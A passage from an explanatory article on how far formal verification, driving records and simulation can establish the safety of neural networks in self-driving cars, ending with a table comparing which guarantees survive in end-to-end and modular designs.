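A faster tool would still need a precise statement to prove. "The car brakes for pedestrians" is a claim about all images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody has a formula for that set.

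The property usually proved for an image network is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel of one particular image changes by more than a small amount. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 30 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the wall behind it has a brightness of 200. If the pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by 170. A proof that allows changes of 2 does not cover even this movement, let alone a different pedestrian. A proof that allows changes of 170 in every pixel would have to cover images in which the pedestrian has disappeared.

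The fifth row of the table shows a way around this. A second network, the generator, produces camera images of a vehicle. One of its five inputs sets the distance to the vehicle, and the others vary the surroundings. "Images of a vehicle about 20 metres ahead" can then be defined precisely as the images the generator produces for distances between 19 and 21 metres and all permitted settings of the other inputs. Engineers can join the generator to the network under test and ask whether the estimated distance is right to within a metre for all of these images.

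But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw a trailer with an unusual load, the proof does not cover that case. Engineers would have to show that the generator covers what real cameras record, which is like showing that a vehicle model covers a real car, but harder. Five numbers are also far too few to describe a busy street.

A less ambitious property avoids the definition. Properties written in the contest's new format can refer to several networks at once, so engineers could state that whenever the object branch reports a pedestrian within 10 metres, the planning branch brakes. A proof would show that the two branches are consistent for all the images in a given set, but not that the object branch detects a pedestrian who is there.

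Rounding causes a smaller problem. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, but real networks compute with limited precision, so a verdict very close to the boundary can change from one computer to another. Some tools also return weaker results. NNV, for example, can use conformal prediction for large networks, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

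### Relying on driving records and simulation

If developers cannot prove properties of the network, they can judge the car by how it drives. Huang argues that rare situations need no separate treatment, because they can be "decomposed into quite normal circumstances that the car knows how to deal with". NVIDIA says its simulators turn real driving into billions of virtual miles. Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, describes Halos Safe, which combines simulation, road trials and fleet monitoring into evidence that a regulator can trace to specific tests.

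There is a good case for driving records as evidence, because they test the whole car, including its perception and worn tyres, and how other drivers react to it, without assuming that any model is correct. A crash with a cyclist appears in the record even if she is missing from the object list, whereas a proof does not cover her. The proof's assumptions, such as the error bounds for perception, also come from measurements. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would need only 220 days to cover the 440 million kilometres that the older estimate requires for a comparison with human drivers.

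A good overall safety record can still hide failures in a rare situation. Suppose the fleet encounters a person lying on an unlit road four times in those 440 million kilometres and avoids the person each time. At 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above 53%, so the car might still run over half the people in that situation. The record is also evidence only about the version of the software that produced it, and Huang promises continuous updates.

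Simulation can repeat the scene thousands of times, but someone first has to think of it, and the simulated person has to look real to the network. Huang's argument has the same weakness, because a network can break a strange scene down into familiar parts only if it recognises those parts.

A proof can replace statistics for unusual movements of road users that the car has detected, because a set-based prediction includes even rare movements such as sudden full braking. But the person on the unlit road is rare because of how he looks, and if perception misses him, the prediction does not include him either. Developers depend on test data for such unusual sights, whichever option they choose.

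Even then, separate perception makes testing easier. A perception system may lose track of a cyclist for a second many times for each crash this causes, so developers can measure these misses long before they have enough crashes to estimate a crash rate. With a network that outputs only a plan, they have much less to measure.

NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz keep the second stack, so they do not rely on driving records alone. In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, Mercedes-Benz chief executive Ola Källenius says "sorry is not going to cut it" when talking about a heavy car at 50 miles an hour.

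### Which guarantees carry over

The table compares an end-to-end car with a modular car that has a verified safety layer. "Unchanged" means the guarantee holds under the same assumptions as before.

| Guarantee | Separate perception for the checker | Network supplies the list | Plan or commands only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car keeps to mapped speed limits and does not reverse | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
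| The car causes no collision while others obey the rules | unchanged | conditional on the network's error bounds | lost |
| The car obeys the rules on distance, priority and traffic lights | unchanged | conditional on the network's error bounds | lost |
| Developers can change the planner without certifying the checker's inputs again | unchanged | lost | lost |

Compliance with the speed limit (first row) can still be proved wherever a map gives the limit, because a checker can take the car's speed from its wheels. Where the limit appears only on a sign, the proof is conditional on the network reading the sign correctly.

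The last row concerns the main practical argument for safety layers. If the network supplies the list, a manufacturer that updates the network every month would have to remeasure the perception errors each time, with enough data to cover rare cases, or keep a second perception system that the updates do not change.
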